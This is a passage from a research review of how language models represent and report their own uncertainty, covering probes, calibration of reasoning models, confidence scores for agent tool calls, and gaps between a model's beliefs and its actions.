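Consistency can be calculated directly from the output probabilities, so a probe on the last layer might just have recovered it from them. To test this, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On science and medicine, the probe still predicted consistency better than accuracy, by as much as before, but its advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. The models therefore represent their own consistency well before the last layer, but predicting accuracy seems to need later computation.

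They compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the model reads a property of its own state that exists for any question. Accuracy tracking is more like third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model succeed and fail. Following consistency on unfamiliar questions is also sensible, because a model that cannot recognize a false belief can do little better than report how firmly it holds it.

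The arithmetic result is harder to explain as a record of the model's past performance. All the test questions belonged to one category, so knowing that category's average accuracy couldn't produce a correlation of 0.99. The trained network must have used something that differs from one multiplication to the next. It might have learned which combinations of digits the model gets wrong, or the adapters, trained on about 108,000 questions, might have learned to do more of the arithmetic themselves. The study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

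In this experiment, the models learned to detect confident errors only on questions similar to the graded ones. This gives reason to doubt that training on outcomes teaches a general ability to detect such errors. However, the results come from small, compressed models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and the measure of similarity depends on a single model.

### Training as a route for existing doubt

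If models rely on their own uncertainty when questions are unfamiliar, training must connect that uncertainty to the confidence score. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B already has a weak ability to evaluate itself, and that later training connects this ability to the model's confidence reports and decisions.

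The study uses two tasks. In one, the model states its confidence about a question, and the researchers compare this with its uncertainty over the answer options when it answers that question separately. In the other, the model decides whether to answer a question or delegate it.

The hypothesis makes four predictions, and the study reports support for each:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence should follow answer uncertainty before training on the task | It did so better than chance in the pretrained model, and more closely after instruction tuning and fine-tuning |
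| Learning should transfer between reports and actions | Training on delegation improved stated confidence |
| Training should make answer uncertainty easier to read at the point where the model reports confidence | Linear probes recovered more of it from those hidden states |
| Changing the relevant directions should change the report | It did, and mostly left answer accuracy alone |

The most informative result is that training the model to delegate also improved its stated confidence. The training labels were only "answer" or "delegate", so the model had no confidence numbers to copy. The improvement is hard to explain unless both tasks draw on some of the same information. But the study compares stated confidence with the model's uncertainty, not with whether its answers were right. It therefore supports the claim that a model's uncertainty can inform its stated confidence. A model could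 pass all four tests and still be certain of wrong answers.

Training a model to express confidence in one task doesn't necessarily help it in another. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compared rating confidence in a single answer with choosing which of two questions the model is more likely to get right. If the model used the same internal confidence signal for both tasks, training on one should help with the other. The gains carried over to new subjects but not between the two tasks. A model may thus have one underlying signal but need to learn separately how to express it in each form. That would fit the weak agreement between the confidence that untrained models express in numbers, words and actions.

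*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* studies the same question in a much larger model. It looks for directions in the hidden states that correlate with uncertainty in the answer's token scores, and argues that the model reuses them in different confidence-related behaviors.

### Are "new signal" and "existing signal" rivals?

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the features a model uses from what it learns about them. A model might be 90% confident internally about both capital cities and drug doses, but get 90% of the capitals and only 50% of the doses right. Training on outcomes can teach it to state 0.9 for capitals and 0.5 for doses. The model could already recognize questions about drug doses, and it learned from the grades that it often gets them wrong.

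A probe trained on the frozen model with the same grades would learn the same thing. Its success on drug doses wouldn't show that the model already represented its own weakness there. The two camps may therefore be describing the same process for questions similar to the graded ones.

The two explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar questions. If training mainly teaches a model to report doubt it already has, the trained confidence should be useful on those questions but miss errors the model makes confidently, which is what Yax and colleagues found. If training creates a general ability to recognize mistakes, it should catch at least some of those errors, but there is little evidence so far that it does.

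To show convincingly that this training teaches a model more than how to report uncertainty it already had, researchers would need to hold that uncertainty fixed. They could take questions on subjects outside the training data and pair right and wrong answers to which the original model gave the same probabilities. If the trained model were still more confident in the right answers, its confidence would have to depend on something other than those probabilities.

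The original model's hidden states might already have contained that information, so the researchers would also need to fit strong probes to every layer of that model with the same graded answers. If the probes failed where the trained model succeeded, this would be good evidence that training had added the information, though not conclusive, since a better probe might still find it.

Even then, the model might simply have learned more about the subject. A network that has learned to multiply can recognize a wrong product, but it would be more useful to have it give the right one. Researchers should check whether the trained network also answers the questions better than the original. Yax and colleagues could not check this because their training had left the network unable to answer.

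Training a second model on the same grades would help show how much of the signal comes from the record of right and wrong answers. Results from Ashuach and colleagues suggest that much of it does.

Teaching a model new facts tests more directly whether its confidence depends on what it knows. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that a model trained to recognize what it knows could also do so for newly taught fictional facts, and that the gains came from changes to a small share of the weights. This is evidence that the model had learned to consult what it currently knows. It doesn't show that training created that ability, because a model that already represented whether a name was familiar, and only lacked a way to report it, would pass the same test.

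## Do the findings hold for reasoning models and agents?

Most of the evidence on internal uncertainty comes from short factual questions and from open models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. But the systems people now rely on often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and many work as agents that run code or call other programs. A reasoning model has usually reached its answer before it writes the final response, so the probability of the answer's tokens may show little uncertainty. For agents, uncertainty is useful only if it affects what they do.

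### Which signals survive a chain of reasoning?

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. For five Qwen3 models, it also took confidence from the base model, as BaseCal does, using the probability that model assigned to either the final answer or the whole reply. The table compares both scores with self-consistency over 100 samples. The calibration error is a version of ECE that penalizes large gaps between confidence and accuracy more heavily.

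| Model | AUROC, base on answer | AUROC, base on whole reply | AUROC, self-consistency | Error, base on answer | Error, base on whole reply | Error, self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
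| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

When the base models scored whole replies, they tended to give wrong replies a higher probability than right ones. Zollo and colleagues suspect this happens because long reasoning differs too much from the text a base model would produce. The base score had the lower calibration error on only one dataset, WebQuestions (0.136 against 0.204), where its AUROC was still 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

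The comparison favors self-consistency, which used 100 replies per question, while the reasoning models' own token probabilities came from a single reply. Even so, those probabilities averaged an AUROC of 0.655 across all models and tasks, so the good results for base-model confidence on short answers don't seem to carry over to long reasoning.

Sampling 100 chains of reasoning for every question is too expensive for most uses. Zollo and colleagues' own method needs only two replies to each of 400 ungraded questions. It records whether the two answers agree, which is a very noisy measure of self-consistency for one question but is right on average. If a model gives the same answer 60% of the time, a second reply will match it with probability 0.6. Writing $B$ for agreement (1 or 0), $S$ for the true self-consistency and $U$ for any score computed from the first reply,

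$$E[B\mid U]=E[S\mid U]$$

Suppose 100 first replies have token probabilities near 0.95, and a second reply agrees with the first in 70 cases. A new reply with a score near 0.95 gets a confidence of 0.70. Isotonic regression fits this mapping across all scores, and after that each new question needs only one reply. The score $U$ can also come from a small classifier that takes the hidden state at the last token as input and predicts agreement.

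These are the averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset:

| Confidence score | Graded answers needed | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole reply | no | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, answer only | no | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | no | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities, corrected by agreement | no | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
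| Hidden-state classifier, trained on agreement | no | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Same, with another model's hidden states | no | 0.083 | 0.159 | 0.705 |
| Hidden-state classifier, trained on right/wrong | yes | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Self-consistency, 100 samples | no | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Agreement is an easy way to correct the average level of confidence, but it improves the ranking of answers much less. Repeated sampling ranked answers far better than any score from a single reply, including the score from the classifier trained on right and wrong answers, though that classifier had only a few hundred to learn from. Repeated sampling may have done better because the last hidden state depends on the one chain of reasoning the model wrote and contains little information about the others it could have written.

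The ECE of self-consistency was 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions, where models may more often repeat the same wrong answer.

### Why reasoning helps stated confidence

Stated confidence did badly in that comparison, but Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that reasoning improves it. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, although their accuracy was almost the same.

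To see how confidence develops, Yoon and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence level before the reasoning began, then stopped it at ten evenly spaced points and asked again. In one example, a model answered "Cleisthenes" every time. Its confidence rose after it wrote down a supporting fact, fell after it brought up Pericles as an alternative, and rose again after it ruled him out. Across many questions, the reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as they wrote. The ordinary assistants' calibration showed no such trend and sometimes got worse.

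They then had GPT-4.1 remove parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning before the model stated its confidence. Cutting the alternatives and the backtracking raised the ECE on TriviaQA the most, to 0.161. Cutting the passage in which the model explicitly assessed its confidence raised it only to 0.063. Cutting phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised the ECE to 0.109 but improved the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. The hedges seem to lower the model's confidence in general more than they help it tell right answers from wrong ones. That last result needs some caution, because GPT-4.1's own knowledge of the answers may have leaked into the edited text.

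A model can benefit from this kind of thinking without being trained as a reasoning model. When the ordinary GLM-4 assistant was given three examples of it, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

A plausible explanation is that reasoning puts some of the model's doubt into text, which the model can use when it states its confidence, as Magistral Small seemed to do. This explanation is compatible with the reasoning contamination that Miao and Ungar describe, because their joint prompt had the model give its rating before the solution.

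The reasoning models did better, but still not well. They seldom stated a confidence below 55%. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, all six had Brier scores between 0.275 and 0.385, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% every time.

The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Zollo and colleagues compared stated confidence with other scores from the same reasoning models. Model size may also matter, since Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning grew with size, and their models were more than twice as large as the largest one Zollo and colleagues tested.

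### Reading confidence from the reasoning

If reasoning puts doubt into text, a separate model could read that text and estimate whether the answer is right. *When Words Fall Short* takes this approach. It fine-tunes a second full-size model on graded replies, with one extra output for the probability of being right. The answering model then trains with the reward

$$R=z-(s-z)^2$$

plus a small term for format. Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the second model's estimate. The formula resembles the one Damani and colleagues use, but the answering model doesn't state a confidence at all. It earns more when its reasoning makes its success or failure easy to judge. The second model then trains on fresh replies, and the cycle repeats once.

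The results for Qwen3-8B, trained on HotpotQA, were as follows. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained with the Brier term | 0.596 | 0.100 | 0.646 | 0.171 |
| Second model, ordinary training of the first | 0.757 | 0.087 | 0.724 | 0.184 |
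| Second model, alternating training | 0.800 | 0.107 | 0.738 | 0.146 |

Most of the gain came from having a second model rather than from the alternating training. Damani and colleagues, by contrast, had found that trained stated confidence did slightly better than a separate classifier. *When Words Fall Short* attributes such earlier results to overfitting. When the second model trained for too long, its Brier score on other datasets worsened from 0.184 to 0.258. But the paper's stated-confidence baseline was also weaker than the one Damani and colleagues reported (an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, with a different Qwen model), which may explain part of the second model's advantage.

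*When Words Fall Short* doesn't establish its conclusion that the model's internal representations contain richer confidence signals than its words. The second model reads only the question and the reply, so its hidden states are not those of the model that wrote the reply, and full fine-tuning on graded answers can build features that neither model had before. This is a form of teaching, and its success shows how much a trained model can extract from the text. Similarly, the agreement method's classifier did as well with hidden states from Gemma-3-4B, which had only read the reply, as with those of the reasoning model itself.

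Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, make a stronger claim for a model's own hidden states. They gave four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large. A linear probe separated the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. In their standard mode, the models continued without expressing any doubt. When the response format required them to state their confidence, they almost always chose the highest or lowest level, and their error rates were about the same at both.

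However, although the probe could detect an earlier error, its score did not predict whether the planted error would lead the model to a wrong final answer on a question it otherwise got right (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53).

Both halves of the result are hard to interpret. A probe on the average of the prompt's token vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached an AUROC of about 0.91. Most of the corruption was therefore detectable from which numbers and words the prompt contained, so the probe's success is weak evidence that the models knew about it. Goel and colleagues fitted the probe only to detect corruption, and one fitted to predict wrong final answers might predict them better. The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so there were few correct answers that corruption could make wrong.

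They report that thinking mode widened the gap, because Qwen3-4B's accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2% while the probe worked as well as before. But the replies in thinking mode averaged only 90 tokens, whereas a related Qwen3-4B model averaged about 1,600 on Zollo and colleagues' factual questions. The program may have cut off the reasoning before the model could answer. If so, the test shows little about reasoning models.

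Acting on the probe's warnings had mixed results. Having Qwen2.5-3B redo the suspect step fixed 21 of 65 problems but introduced errors in 16 that had been right. A gentler policy sampled four continuations and kept the one with the lowest probe score. It fixed four problems and broke one, and on Llama-3.1-8B it fixed four and broke none, using roughly ten times the usual computation.

### Should the agent make the call?

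For an agent, an error is often a wrong action, such as calling an outside program with the wrong date. If a wrong call does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should act only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, so it needs a good confidence score.

In *MICE for CATs* (2025), Subramani, Eisner and colleagues build such a score from the model's internal layers. They get a rough draft of the tool call from each layer by passing its hidden states through the output matrix, then measure how similar each draft is to the final call. A classifier uses these similarities and the call's probability to predict whether the call is right. The idea is that a call that forms gradually across the layers deserves more trust than one that appears suddenly in the last layer.

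*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) tests MICE on three Llama 3 models with 50 different tools. Ordinary rescaling made the models' probabilities well calibrated by pulling them towards the average success rate. At medium and high risk, a system that relied on these rescaled probabilities never called a tool. MICE had a similarly low calibration error but more varied scores, so a system using it could still make the calls with the highest scores. For tools left out of training, MICE did only about as well as the rescaled probabilities.

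A successor, ACUTE, feeds the hidden states directly to the classifier. Subramani scores the resulting decisions from 0 (always the wrong choice) to 1 (always the right one), averaged over levels of risk and six models:

| Confidence score | Calibration error, tool calls | Decisions, tool calls | Decisions, exam questions | Decisions, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output probability | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
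| Rescaled output probability | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| ACUTE | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

On tool calls, the rescaled probability was better calibrated but led to worse decisions. Similarly, the constant score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it is the same for every answer. Hidden states clearly helped on tool calls but added almost nothing on summaries. The comparison also left out P(True) and repeated sampling, which might have narrowed the gap.

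### When belief and action come apart

MICE assumes that a program outside the model will act on the score. An agent left to itself may not act on its own estimates. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model that had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a small grid. Probes estimated where the model represented itself as being, and a second model inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The gap for a chosen action $a$ is

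$$\max_{a'}\sum_s q(s)\,V(s,a')-\sum_s q(s)\,V(s,a)$$

where $q(s)$ is the probe's probability for state $s$ and $V(s,a)$ is the value of the position that $a$ leads to. Suppose that, given the probabilities, moving left is worth 0.8 on average and moving right 0.1. An agent that moves right has a gap of 0.7.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes' estimates of the model's location became less precise as it reasoned, so a better estimate of its position doesn't explain the smaller gap. But the value model predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the moves becoming easier to model.

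The model's preferred move typically stopped changing halfway through the reasoning and was nearly always fixed hundreds of tokens before it appeared in the text. A confidence score taken at the end would therefore mostly measure how committed the model was to that move.

A probe might also read a representation that the model doesn't use to choose its moves. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) answers that the same gap appears between a model's actions and the beliefs it states in words, which can be measured without a probe.

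The beliefs a model states as it acts can also be badly wrong. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tests models on a chess variant in which players win by capturing a royal piece whose identity the opponent can secretly change. On each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which piece was royal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given more than a 50% chance of being royal, and only one was. Four other configurations, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right in 14% to 50% of such captures, but each made only 8 to 24 of them.

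Joshi found no method, including a program with access to the game's internal state, that reliably beat an even guess at the royal piece once its identity could change. So the model's mistake was stating high confidence about something it couldn't work out. Its beliefs also seem to have had little connection to its moves. On turns when it named at least two candidates and captured a piece, the captured piece was among them 26% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A score like this would give little protection to a developer who lets an agent act only when its stated confidence is high enough.

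### Guessing in frontier models

Most public evidence on the strongest commercial models is about their behavior. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it either answers wrongly or declines. It is easy to confuse with the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 50%, but a quarter of its answers are wrong. Another model gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60. Its rate is 25%, but half of its answers are wrong. A model that always declined would have a rate of zero.

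The rate therefore mainly measures how often a model declines when it would otherwise be wrong. It doesn't measure how many right answers the model also withholds by declining, so it can't replace an AUROC or a full trade-off curve.

Published tests of stated confidence cover smaller commercial models. *When Words Fall Short* tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, and found AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.67 on HotpotQA and 0.56 to 0.69 on mathematics.

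### Who can use the internal signal?

A company that trains a model can read everything inside it, and so can anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware. Customers of a commercial interface generally can't see the hidden states, and often can't see the token probabilities either. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these customers can't use their probe, and Yoon and colleagues cite the lack of access as a reason to study stated confidence.

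Customers can still sample repeated answers, though the price rises with the length of the reasoning, or fit a curve to stated confidence using their own graded questions. Zollo and colleagues' agreement method is cheaper than repeated sampling, and it can use an open model to read the replies instead of relying on hidden states. But they tested that version on open models whose full reasoning was available, and it may work less well where a provider hides the reasoning or shows only a summary.

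Providers could share the signal without exposing the hidden states, by returning a probe's score with each answer or by training the model to state it, as in Cacioli's probe-targeted training. Until they do, or publish their own tests, outsiders can't directly check whether probes on the largest commercial models detect uncertainty that the replies don't express.
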